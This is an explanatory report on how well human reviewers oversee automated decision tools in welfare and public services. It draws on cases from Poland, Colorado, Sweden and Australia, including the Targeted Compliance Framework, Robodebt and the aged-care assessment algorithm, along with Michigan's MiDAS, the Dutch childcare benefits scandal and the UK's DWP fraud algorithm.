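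The ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire from clients so that they could not tailor their answers to get a better profile. Clients therefore heard what seemed to be open questions, while counsellors chose answers from a preset list. Suppose a counsellor asks Ruth Keller what she is ready to do to improve her chances of finding work. She says she would work nights again if there were a second aide on the floor. The list includes working in a multi-shift system, but no option mentions a second aide. The counsellor has to decide whether her answer counts as readiness, and Ruth cannot correct the choice because she never sees it.

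### Why counsellors left the category alone

Counsellors could change the proposed profile, but according to the ministry's figures they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Almost half of counsellors (49.3%) had done so at least once. These figures are consistent with each other, because counsellors had an average of 234 unemployed clients each in 2014. If each client was profiled once, a rate of 0.58% means about 1.4 changes per counsellor. Later research on the tool puts the share of changes below 4%, so the rate may have been higher in later years.

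Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute this reluctance partly to the work and scrutiny involved in changing a profile. Counsellors in Poland had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a highlighted warning that it registered all changes. Accepting the profile required no justification. Workshop participants in the Netherlands had raised a similar arrangement as a possible problem with the Avola tool.

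Counsellors also had little time. In December 2014 the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. At that speed, counsellors probably did not ask some of the questions. A justification that took two minutes to write would have lengthened the average interview by nearly 40%.

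The ministry's handbook told counsellors that they could change a profile if they sensed that a client's attitude did not match their answers. This advice was meant to catch false answers. It would not have helped a counsellor notice that an honest client's situation did not fit the questionnaire.

Counsellors accepted the profiles even when they lacked confidence in the tool. In an official evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that even staff who criticised the algorithm were reluctant to override it. An official looking only at the log could easily have mistaken the scarcity of overrides for approval.

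### Changing the answers instead

Some counsellors influenced the profile without ever overriding it. HIIG describes three ways counsellors used the tool. Many treated the computer as the decision-maker, others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and others adjusted the profile to what the client expected. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* likewise found that staff worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it.

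The preset answers made some of this unavoidable. A question about what made it difficult for the client to take up work had 22 possible answers, none of which covered homelessness or a criminal record. Counsellors told the researchers how they dealt with homeless clients. One chose "too much competition" if the main obstacle seemed to be the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if it seemed to be personal hygiene. Another approach was to look for a related problem that was on the list, such as poor health. In one office, staff made sure homeless people were placed in profile III whatever their score.

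The figure of 0.58% therefore understates counsellors' influence, which they did not always use to help the client. Putting a homeless person in profile III, for example, closed off nearly all regular support. Overriding a profile at least left a written reason that someone else could check, but when a counsellor chose a different answer, the file showed only that answer and a matching profile. The client could not object, and a manager who later read a homeless man's file would have found the answer "too much competition" with no explanation of why the counsellor chose it.

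This also limits what an agency can learn from comparing its reviewers' decisions with a tool's recommendations. If the reviewer supplies the data, the recommendation is partly the reviewer's work. To separate the reviewer's influence from the tool's, the agency would need to record what the client said or have a second person enter the answers independently. Data entry does not count as meaningful involvement under the British regulator's draft guidance, even though it may have been the main way counsellors in Poland affected the result.

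### Four groups of factors

Most research on why people follow computers too readily has looked at the limits of human attention and judgement. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that the workplace matters too. From a mixed-methods study of the Polish tool, she identifies four groups of factors that shape how well frontline staff can oversee an automated system: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The earlier findings from Poland fit these groups roughly as follows.

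| Group | Findings from Polish job centres |
|---|---|
| Policy | The ministry allowed changes but required a justification and could inspect it |
| Organisation | Counsellors had 234 clients each on average, interviews lasted about five minutes, and offices earned bonuses for getting people into work |
| Professionalism | Some counsellors left the decision to the computer, while others relied on their own assessment |
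| Technology | The software offered only preset answers and warned staff that it registered every change |

Training could help counsellors who think the computer is supposed to decide, but it would not give them more time or remove the ministry's scrutiny. These factors can also reinforce one another, since typing a justification is a bigger burden for a counsellor with five minutes per client.

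The bonuses gave offices a reason to accept some profiles. One manager told staff to offer extra training to motivated people in profile I, because they were likely to find work and improve the office's results. The manager called this "picking raisins". People in profile III saw a counsellor as rarely as twice a year, while people in profile II might see one every week. A counsellor who moved someone from profile III to profile II could therefore add dozens of meetings a year to an already heavy workload.

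The government withdrew the tool in 2019, for reasons that had little to do with counsellors' oversight of it. The Human Rights Commissioner had referred it to the Constitutional Tribunal, mainly on the formal ground that parliament, not the minister, should have specified which personal data the tool could use. The Tribunal agreed in 2018 and did not have to decide whether a counsellor who had five minutes, and whose overrides were logged, was really making the decision.

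### Recordings of child protection meetings

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to say, whereas a recording captures the discussion itself. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of suspected child maltreatment. The meetings were part of a trial, separate from the one by Grimon and Mills, in which the county randomly assigned teams to see or not to see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child being removed from home within two years.

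Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, though some took one minute and others 40. They read the family's history and the new report and discussed what to do. Teams with access to the score opened it only after reaching an initial view. They could then change their decision, but the score did not come with a recommendation.

Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and largely ignored those in between. One said of a score of 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed the share of children at each score who were later removed from home, which was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20, but caseworkers discussed only the score. They had to make a yes-or-no decision, but no team in the transcripts settled on a level of risk that would justify an investigation.

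Caseworkers accepted a score without question when it matched their decision, and looked for faults in the tool when it didn't. Some of their objections were sound. For example, they pointed out that the tool could not take account of an injury described in the new report, since it used only historical records. Others came from misunderstanding the tool. Caseworkers expected the score to rise with parents' criminal records, which the tool did not use. Everyone had received three hours of training, but some admitted they hadn't read the materials.

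Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but a score of 16 led a caseworker to point out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling that case. Only some of the 207 reports came with a visible score, so the rate of change was higher than two in 207, but still low.

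The researchers also found no statistically significant relationship between the scores and the decisions to investigate, which they regard as further evidence that the scores had little influence. This test is weak because the estimate is so imprecise. It is consistent with a child who scored 20 having anywhere from less than a fifth to about three times the odds of being investigated as a child who scored 1. Even a clear relationship would not have proved influence, because the scores and the teams' decisions might have reflected the same facts. The transcripts are better evidence because they record what caseworkers said after they opened the score.

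Staff rarely changed the computer's profile in Poland or the view their team had already formed in Colorado. The order of work may explain part of this difference, which fits the experiments in which people resisted wrong advice better if they answered first. But the Colorado teams also had more time, colleagues to argue with and a tool that did not propose a decision. It is unclear whether their resistance to the tool was good for children, because the transcripts do not show which decisions were right. In the other Colorado trial, teams that could consult a similar score seemed to make better choices about which families to investigate.

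The recordings also have limits. They come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and caseworkers knew that researchers would study them. "Yes, this is why they're watching us," one said. Eiermann and colleagues doubt that people censored themselves much, because they chatted freely about their personal lives during the meetings. But they could still have taken more care than usual over their decisions.

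### What Swedish staff understood

A reviewer who wants to reject a recommendation has to judge whether it is wrong, which is harder if nobody can explain how it was produced. For *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (2024), Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson interviewed 15 people at the Swedish Public Employment Service in 2021 about the profiling tool it then used. About half were caseworkers, and the rest were managers and strategists.

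Some described the tool as a "black box". A strategist said officials could try to explain what information went into it, but not why it reached a particular decision. The tool was a neural network, a type of model whose calculations even specialists find hard to follow. Caseworkers did see a list of the ten most important factors in each recommendation, so the 2023 tool was not the first to offer such a list.

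Berman and colleagues found several problems with this list. It was produced by a method called LIME, which approximates the complex model around a single case with a simpler one, and the approximation is not always accurate. The software also always put the length of the current spell of unemployment first, whether or not it mattered most. The list also left out two things that could determine the outcome. The service sometimes moved the cut-offs between categories, and it randomly reversed some recommendations close to a cut-off to study the effects of its programmes. A caseworker comparing two similar jobseekers with different recommendations might have searched the list for a reason when the difference was due to chance.

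Caseworkers also had little control over the explanation jobseekers received. The software generated the text of the decision, which listed four factors, and the service told staff not to change it. For comparison, Berman and colleagues quote a model letter from the Swedish Social Insurance Agency that reduces a person's sickness benefit because they have worked 24 hours a week, which is more than half time. A reviewer can check the hours against the rule, and the recipient knows what to dispute. A factor such as "your city of residence" gives neither of them anything comparable to check.

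Some staff said in interviews that they felt unable to understand the tool, but the interviews did not test anyone's understanding. Researchers could test it by showing caseworkers pairs of jobseekers and asking which one the tool would recommend for support, and why. Berman and colleagues also take an internal guide on how the model works as a sign that staff found the list inadequate. That is plausible, but an agency might write such a guide for any new system.

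### Checking what staff say about themselves

Berman and colleagues conclude that Swedish caseworkers could not oversee the tool or make independent decisions. The override records from 2022 support this only where a change needed a committee's approval. Elsewhere, the rules made it easy to disagree with the tool, and caseworkers often rejected its advice to put someone in a programme, though they may not have understood the tool.

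Interviews can also mislead because people tend to describe their motives favourably. A Polish counsellor said she kept her meetings with people in profile III short because they might be ill or not interested in a job: "I don't waste my time and I don't waste hers." She may have believed this, but the short meetings also made her job easier, and the interview can't show which reason mattered more. Similarly, a counsellor who never thought about changing a profile might blame the paperwork when a researcher asks.

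A few interviews can show that a practice exists, such as recording homelessness as "too much competition", but not how common it is. Staff who agree to talk may also be more critical of a tool than their colleagues, or use it more carefully. The ministry's timings support the Polish researchers' account of haste, which makes it more convincing than their account of motives.

An agency could test the explanations its staff give by changing one condition at a time. It could stop requiring a written justification for overrides in a random half of its offices, and have the software record every answer that a counsellor edits after the interview. If overrides rose in those offices and edits fell, counsellors had probably been changing answers to avoid the paperwork of overriding the result. If neither changed, the agency would have reason to look at caseloads or bonuses next.

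## Official investigations of stopped and recovered payments

An ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about public bodies, can interview staff and also obtain internal emails, legal advice and recordings of telephone calls. These can show when a payment stopped, what the official handling the case could see, and how long an agency knew about a fault before it acted. They can't be used to estimate how often human review fails, because investigators usually start with something that has already gone badly wrong and have little reason to examine an office whose reviewers correct every bad recommendation.

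### How a missed appointment ended a payment

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises jobseekers who miss appointments, apply for too few jobs or neglect other compulsory tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia pays the benefits and decides on the heavier penalties. Contracted employment service providers set most people's tasks and report failures. A computer system does much of this work automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains how the two agencies came to cancel payments unlawfully from April 2022 to July 2024.

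A jobseeker who fails to do a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether the person can meet the requirements. If it decides they can, they enter the "Penalty Zone", where the first further failure costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. After the third, the payment is cancelled, and the person has to reapply and goes four weeks without money. In 2025 the main unemployment payment was usually between $715 and $836 a fortnight, already below the estimated poverty line of $978 for a single adult.

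Until 8 April 2022, the law required officials to impose the penalty if someone in the Penalty Zone had no reasonable excuse for a failure. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may", so officials also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response in that person's circumstances. The government's notes on the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

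Suppose Ruth Keller lives in Australia and already has two penalties. She oversleeps, misses a nine o'clock appointment and arrives at two. The table shows what would happen to her payment under the new law.

| Step | What happened | Ruth's payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider reports the missed appointment | The system suspends it immediately |
| 2 | A Services Australia official speaks to Ruth and asks for her reasons | Suspended |
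| 3 | The official decides that she has no reasonable excuse | Suspended |
| 4 | The official should now consider whether cancellation is the right response, but does not | Suspended |
| 5 | The official records the failure | The system cancels it immediately |

The software left no step between recording a failure and cancelling the payment. Officials did not try to add one, and the Ombudsman found that they "did not embark upon that discretionary consideration". Of the four conditions for effective review, the power to amend was the most clearly missing, because even an official with one case and ample time would still have set off the cancellation.

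Yet officials did consider the question they thought they had to answer. From April 2022 to July 2024, they investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported for people in the Penalty Zone. They rejected 27% of these reports after speaking to the jobseeker, most often because of a medical condition or confusion about the requirement, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). A manager who judged oversight by how often officials disagreed with providers would have been reassured, even though nobody was considering the question that Parliament had added.

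### Why nobody used the discretion

DEWR believed the amendment merely brought the law into line with what officials already did, so neither agency changed its procedures or software. DEWR's policy staff assumed the department's lawyers knew how the automated process worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording. DEWR later told the Ombudsman that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

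The cancellations were unlawful because neither the program nor the official considered whether to cancel. Automating them was not in itself unlawful, since Australian law permits automated social security decisions. The courts have not settled whether a program can exercise a discretion, and the Ombudsman advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating discretionary decisions.

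Services Australia came close to catching the mistake. In April 2021, it asked DEWR why "must" had been removed and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR repeated by email that the bill would support existing processes and not change them. The Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again, and the bill went to Parliament a month later. Both agencies were working quickly on a large bill, and this change was a small part of it.

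Later quality checks missed the problem because the people who designed them also assumed that the automatic cancellations were lawful. DEWR tested whether its software followed the department's business rules, but could not show the Ombudsman that anyone had compared those rules with the law. Services Australia did check whether decisions had support in legislation, but assumed that automatic cancellations did. A test with deliberately planted errors would probably have failed in the same way. If the experts who set the right answers had believed that a payment must be cancelled when the recipient had no excuse, they would have marked every unlawful cancellation as correct.

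DEWR had already found other faults in the system. In April 2020, its IT staff discovered that the software was keeping some people in the Penalty Zone too long. That error and a similar one affected 1,165 people. The repairs caused a third error, which wrongly applied 99 penalties to 73 people. Officials therefore also lacked reliable case data, and an official speaking to someone in the Penalty Zone would have had little reason to suspect that the person should no longer be there.

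### Ten months from warning to pause

In September 2023, outside lawyers advising DEWR on a separate issue warned that the cancellations might be unlawful. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the warning.

The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped cancelling payments as soon as it heard of the risk, but concluded that the draft advice gave it enough certainty to act. By waiting, DEWR made jobseekers bear the risk that its decisions were unlawful. If cancellations occurred at a steady rate, about 350 came after the lawyers' warning and more than 100 after the draft advice. A pause would have done DEWR little harm by comparison, because it could have imposed valid penalties later, whereas jobseekers needed money for food immediately.

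DEWR also took a long time to disclose the problem. It briefed the Ombudsman in late November 2024 and mentioned possible errors in a note to its published statistics the next day. The Secretary, the department's most senior official, described the problem to a Senate committee in February 2025. Earlier that month, Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that their next failure could lead to cancellation, although it had stopped applying that penalty seven months before.

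### 964 people or 1,009

The agencies cancelled the payments of 964 people without exercising the discretion that the 2022 law had introduced. Some people lost their payment more than once, so there were 985 cancellations in total. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* gives the same two figures.

Information Age reported a larger figure of 1,009, which includes 45 people whose payments the system cancelled after the July 2024 pause. Those cancellations came under a different section of the law, which applies when someone whose payment is suspended does not re-engage within four weeks. DEWR paused cancellations under that section on 24 September 2024. The total is correct, but it combines cancellations under two legal powers, so 964 is the right number for the failure to exercise discretion.

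Neither figure counts everyone whom the framework may have harmed. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) quotes the legal organisation Economic Justice Australia's estimate that about 310,000 people had their payments cancelled illegally. The Ombudsman's second report acknowledges concerns about cancellations under the four-week rule but does not investigate them, so this much larger number remains an advocate's estimate.

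DEWR's later review of the 985 cancellations gives some idea of how much the missing step mattered. By 1 December 2025, the department had recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases, about two-thirds. It had repaid 604 people an average of about $1,445, roughly four weeks' benefit.

It is less clear how many of these people would have kept their payments if officials had followed the law. The Ombudsman says DEWR's policy was to compensate only people whose payments would have continued. DEWR, however, says that in the first stage it repaid people if the original decision had not taken account of all the relevant information on file. An official who had considered that information might still have cancelled some of the payments. On either description, proper consideration could have changed the outcome in far more than a few unusual cases.

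### What the officials had to work with

The second investigation looked at whether the decisions leading to the cancellations were fair. First Nations people made up 46% of those who lost their payments, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or great difficulty with reading.

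Officials often knew little about the person they were assessing. The Ombudsman's staff observed Services Australia interviews and found that providers' notes were minimal and generic. The result depended mostly on how well the jobseeker could explain their circumstances to an official they had never dealt with before. That puts people at a disadvantage if they are ill, ashamed or unsure what is relevant. Two people with the same problem could also get different decisions because only one of them mentioned it.

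Figures from July to September 2024 support this. In 51% of 3,820 assessments, Services Australia decided that the jobseeker could not meet the requirements the provider had set. In about 60% of these cases, the main reason was newly disclosed information. Providers may not have asked for it or written down the answer, and some people may have preferred not to tell them. The figures do not show how often each explanation applied, but they do show that the official often needed a fact that was missing from the file.

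People in the Penalty Zone also had their payment suspended as soon as the provider reported a failure, before an official had heard their side. Other jobseekers had five business days to respond first. Officials later rejected 27% of the reports, so roughly 4,900 of these immediate suspensions were probably based on reports that officials rejected. The Ombudsman recommended giving everyone the five days.

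People who wanted to challenge a cancellation had little information to help them. Services Australia's template letter stated only that the person had no reasonable excuse for missing a requirement, and it put the right to a review in small print at the end. An official was also supposed to explain that right by phone, but in one of the four recordings the Ombudsman's staff examined, the official did not mention it. Four recordings are too few to show how common this was.

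The Ombudsman found the compensation process unfair too. DEWR's first letter did not tell people when or why it had cancelled their payment. About 300 people were not compensated at first. They could send further evidence, but for some the events were more than three years old, and only 54 people had sent any by December 2025. Some of the others may have had nothing to add, but a process that relies on people coming forward will miss many with a good case.

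### The return of the penalties

Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an independent review that DEWR commissioned, was also highly critical of the software. According to the Ombudsman, Deloitte could give no assurance about the integrity of the software's decisions. Deloitte later reissued the review to correct faulty citations but left its findings unchanged. The review compared Australia with New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. InnovationAus' *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier* reports that none of these countries relied so heavily on automation, and that they used it mostly for analysis, not enforcement.

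Both agencies accepted the recommendations that concerned them in the first report, and DEWR accepted those in the second in its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025). The government announced $44 million to repair the framework, much of it for "human decision-makers", according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (August 2026), DEWR's Secretary, Simon Duggan, repeated the commitment to human involvement and promised that officials would exercise discretion where the law requires it.

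The second promise is the important one, because a human had already taken part in all 985 unlawful cancellations. New staff will make a difference only if the software lets them record a failure without cancelling the payment and someone tells them they may. An auditor could check this by counting how often officials find no reasonable excuse but let the payment continue. If the count is zero across thousands of cases, officials are probably still not using their discretion.

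DEWR restarted two parts of the framework on 26 October 2026. Jobseekers can again lose their payment if they do not re-engage within four weeks of being told to, and providers can again suspend the payments of people who refuse suitable work. DEWR has corrected how the software calculates the four weeks and made its notices clearer. Before suspending a payment, providers must now declare that they are satisfied the person refused work. The declaration shows who is responsible, but a provider can make it without considering the case.

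DEWR has not resumed cancellations for persistent failures and expects to bring them back in early 2027. It has also held back the penalty for people who leave a job voluntarily. Under that rule, Ruth's resignation from the nursing home would count against her unless she satisfied the department that leaving was reasonable. An official would need to see her text messages to decide that properly.

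The Antipoverty Centre and four other organisations objected to the restart. They reported that callers to the department's telephone line routinely waited more than three hours for help with unfair penalties. A deadline of five business days protects people only if they can reach someone who can act on what they say.

Another safeguard is missing. In 2022 Parliament required DEWR's Secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, which would set rules for digital employment services on matters such as natural justice, bias and accessibility. DEWR set aside its draft after the Robodebt inquiry so that the framework would be consistent with wider government reforms. It consulted on a new draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses when the penalties resumed.

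### Robodebt

Robodebt, which began in 2015, was an Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of benefits. It spread a person's yearly income, taken from tax records, evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, would have a yearly income of $26,000. Averaging gives $1,000 a fortnight, so this person would appear to have failed to report $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. Staff had previously looked into such mismatches, for example by obtaining payslips from employers. The scheme largely removed that step and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing.

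The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. A Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that removing the human element had been a key factor in the harm. Reviewers lacked the case data they needed, because nobody collected the fortnightly earnings on which the benefit depended. Even with plenty of time and full authority, a reviewer who had only the yearly total could not have corrected the debt. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* records that the commission recommended a clear path for people to seek review of automated decisions. When the commission reported, the unlawful cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework had been going on for 15 months.

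### Michigan's second look

Michigan's fraud system, MiDAS, had a similar flaw. It could spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months and flag possible fraud if the result differed from the weekly amounts the worker had reported. It then sent multiple-choice questions, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the person didn't answer in time, the system could find fraud and impose a penalty without any official examining the claim. More than 20,000 people were falsely accused, many of them because of this process.

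The state's unemployment agency later had staff re-examine findings from 2013 to 2015. According to figures the agency released in 2017, the staff reversed 85% of about 40,000 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of about 22,600 in which a human had some part. The difference does not measure how much human involvement helped, because the agency had not assigned claims to the two groups at random. The reviewing staff also knew that the system had been discredited, which may have made them more willing to reverse its findings.

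Still, a 44% error rate in fraud findings is poor for any kind of review. The findings made by computer alone had no reviewer who could have used time, data or authority. For the other findings, the figures do not show which of these the reviewers lacked, but case data is a likely candidate. Fraud requires intent, and an official who had only mismatched records and an unanswered questionnaire knew almost nothing about the claimant's intent.

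### What caseworkers know about a risk score

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a model that gave applications a risk score and sent those with the highest scores to staff for checking. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that staff received no information about what had produced a high score. A caseworker therefore could not tell whether to look for a forged invoice or whether the parent had been flagged for not being a Dutch citizen. Staff who don't know what they are looking for may treat any small irregularity as confirmation that the flag was correct.

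Caseworkers lacked adequate access to the data behind the recommendation, and they had little power to reduce a debt even when they thought the parent had made an innocent mistake. For years, officials and courts read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit if they had failed to pay or document even a small part of their own contribution. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model was only one cause. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childcare agency those parents used.

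British officials who check benefit claims do not see the fraud algorithm's score, according to Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*. Foxglove, a campaign group, began investigating the algorithm with a disabled people's organisation in 2021 because the algorithm appeared to target disabled claimants unfairly. It learned that the Department for Work and Pensions gives caseworkers a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases, so they can't assume that any given case scored high. Foxglove concluded that the score does not influence the outcome of the review and ended the case.

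That conclusion is somewhat more credible because Foxglove had hoped to prove the opposite, but it relies heavily on the department's account. Even a hidden score can affect people if it makes some of them more likely to be checked, and Foxglove does not give the proportions of high and low scores in the mix. On this account, none of the four conditions is known to have failed, though caseworkers may still have had too many cases or too little time.

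Hiding a score prevents staff from relying on it too much, but also from using it well, which child protection teams in Colorado seem to have managed. It also helps an agency test its algorithm. If caseworkers who cannot see the scores find more errors in high-scoring claims than in low-scoring ones, the algorithm is helping to identify errors, but if they find the same number in both, the agency has no good reason to use it.

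### Eight reasons to choose from

Software can prevent a reviewer from fully explaining a decision, even a correct one. The Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsman's *The Swedish Public Employment Service is criticised for shortcomings* (2025) concerns decisions to remove people from the register of jobseekers, which can cost them their unemployment benefit. The case officer could not write a complete justification because the software required a choice from eight preset reasons, which the officer could only supplement in a free-text field. The Ombudsman called it unacceptable that the system made it harder for officers to give clear reasons, and warned that the results could be misleading or inaccurate.

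The condition that failed was the power to amend, because the officer had only limited control over the stated reasons. Suppose an officer removes Ruth from the register because she did not reply to two letters, but the nearest preset reason is that she is not looking for work. She might appeal with a list of her job applications, which would answer the stated reason but not the real one. She could lose without learning that she needed to explain what had happened to the letters.

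A free-text field reduces this risk if officers have time to use it, but they would first have to notice that the preset reason was wrong. The Ombudsman reached similar decisions in three other cases and had criticised the service several times before. This suggests a persistent fault in the software rather than one careless officer, though four complaints cannot show how many of the service's decisions gave the wrong reason.

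## Australian home care assessors who may not change an algorithm's result

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) decides how much government funding an older person gets for care at home. It does not set anyone's cash income, but people whose funding is too low have to pay for extra help themselves or go without it. The government describes the tool as a fixed set of rules, not AI, according to HelloCare (2025). An assessor can spend up to three hours on a client with complex needs and so has information that could improve the result, but may not change the funding level, however wrong it seems. The Swiss experiment on maths results had the opposite problem, because participants could change the answer but had almost no information to improve it with.

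### From answers to a funding level

The funding comes from Support at Home, a programme that began on 1 November 2025. An assessor from a contracted organisation questions the older person and enters the answers in the tool. An assessment delegate then checks the assessment and makes the formal decision. The algorithm can put the person at one of eight funding levels, direct them to a separate home support programme, or classify them as ineligible for ongoing help. A second algorithm sets their priority in the queue.

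The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released documents under freedom of information law that describe how the algorithm sets the level. The algorithm first identifies what the person can and cannot do, then accounts for how far their needs are already met. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than similar cases.

An assessor asks Joan, an invented 84-year-old widow with arthritis, whether she can get to places out of walking distance. The possible answers are "Without help", "With some help" and "Completely unable". On good days Joan takes the bus alone, but two or three days a week she can't leave the house. The assessor selects "With some help" and describes the bad days in a free-text field. The algorithm uses only the selected answer. Officials told a Senate inquiry that free text helps the assessor write a support plan, according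 to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, but it doesn't affect the plan's funding.

The tool is a set of rules, but the published rules spell out only its first two stages. The third stage uses regression equations, which multiply each factor by a weight and add up the results. The department built the algorithm from data on about 22,000 assessments. The same answers should always give the same level, but a delegate can't check the third stage against the published rules as she could check a minimum-earnings test.

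In October 2025, an official wrote in an internal email that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". A year later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box", according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Both descriptions can be right, because a formula may be simple enough to explain but unpublished.

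Assessors see the algorithm's result only after they finalise the assessment, when they can no longer edit their answers. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* tells them to accept the result unless they want to recommend a different kind of service, such as residential care, end-of-life care or a short course of restorative care. They are not allowed to move someone from one ongoing level to another, or to give ongoing support to someone the algorithm finds ineligible. Clients from the previous programme keep their old level if the new result is lower.

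The software still lets assessors select a different ongoing level, although they have no legal authority to change the result. The guide warns them not to do so and warns delegates not to approve such a change. By contrast, the law gave the officials who cancelled jobseekers' payments a choice that their software left out.

### How assessors lost the override

During the tool's early development in 2022, assessors tried it on actors playing older people and could override its results. The department then ran a three-month trial in 2023 that collected 22,002 assessments and hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data.

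Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would work alongside human funding decisions. Its review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. It also advised that such systems should run for a period before they directly affect funding. The data were limited for some problems. Fewer than 3% of participants, or about 660 people, had completed each of the scales for incontinence and depression, probably because most did not meet the criteria for using them.

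Officials told the Senate inquiry that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Yet HelloCare reports that about a year later, in May 2025, departmental guidance still allowed assessors to accept or adjust the results. The restriction appeared in a new edition of the assessment manual, which the department planned to send out on 31 October 2025, the day before it took effect. In talking points prepared for calls to the assessment organisations, officials presented the change as a clarification but also described the circumstances for overriding as "now limited".

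According to the talking points, if an assessor overrode a level anyway, the software would prompt the assessor for a reason, and the department would monitor overrides and follow up with the organisation, at first through support and education. If asked whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people, officials were to answer no and suggest using culturally appropriate questionnaires within the tool.

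Independent senator David Pocock asked the department what a delegate was for if she could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, an official responsible for home support, replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. She described the assessor's decision as running the algorithm and confirming that the answers accurately represent the person. This could catch a wrong answer, but it would probably not count as meaningful involvement under the British regulator's draft criteria, which require authority to alter the decision and exclude people who only enter the data.

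### The case for one result

The government's best argument is that human discretion made the old system unfair. Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the inquiry that people with similar needs received vastly different support depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved 20% to 25% of home care packages at level four, the highest, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. Differences in people's health could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. Pugh also cited $4 billion of unspent package money as a sign that some people had received more than they needed, though clients may leave money unspent because they can't find a provider.

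Because funding is limited, a generous override for one person can leave less for another. An assessor who has spent three hours in Joan's kitchen may find it easy to raise her level, and will never meet the person who waits longer because of it. If some assessors did this often and others never did, the amount of care would again depend on the assessor. The Swiss experiment and the Swedish employment records also give some support to the government's position, since people in both who departed from an algorithm's recommendations made the results slightly worse on average.

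The department also relies on the law. The Aged Care Act requires delegates to follow the criteria in the rules when they choose a level, and the department reads section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 as not allowing a different ongoing level. This explains why delegates have to comply, but it doesn't show that the rules are good.

The department attributes wrong results to the answers assessors enter, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Pugh told senators that the tool was "only as strong as the information entered into it". If bad answers cause nearly all the bad results, correcting the answers is better than allowing overrides, because it fixes the mistake and still applies the same formula to everyone.

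### Right answers and wrong results

Critics reply that the result can be wrong even when every answer is right. The clearest example is motor neurone disease, which progressively paralyses people. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the tool repeatedly failed to identify rapidly worsening cases as urgent. On 3 June 2026, the government announced a priority pathway for people with the disease. An assessor who knew the diagnosis could have seen the urgency much earlier, but the rules did not allow her to act on it. People with other fast-moving illnesses still depend on the tool's questions.

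HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) mentions a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during the ten-month wait the algorithm had assigned him. His case concerned priority rather than the funding level, but assessors are not allowed to change either.

Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* reports a less convincing criticism, that errors in the tool's 11 validated measures compound when the measures are used together. This is a good reason to test the whole tool, but it does not show that the results are wrong. If a result required all 11 measures to be right, and each was independently right 95% of the time, the result would be correct only 57% of the time. But assessors use only the measures that a client needs, and an error in one may be too small to change the level or may cancel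 out an error in another.

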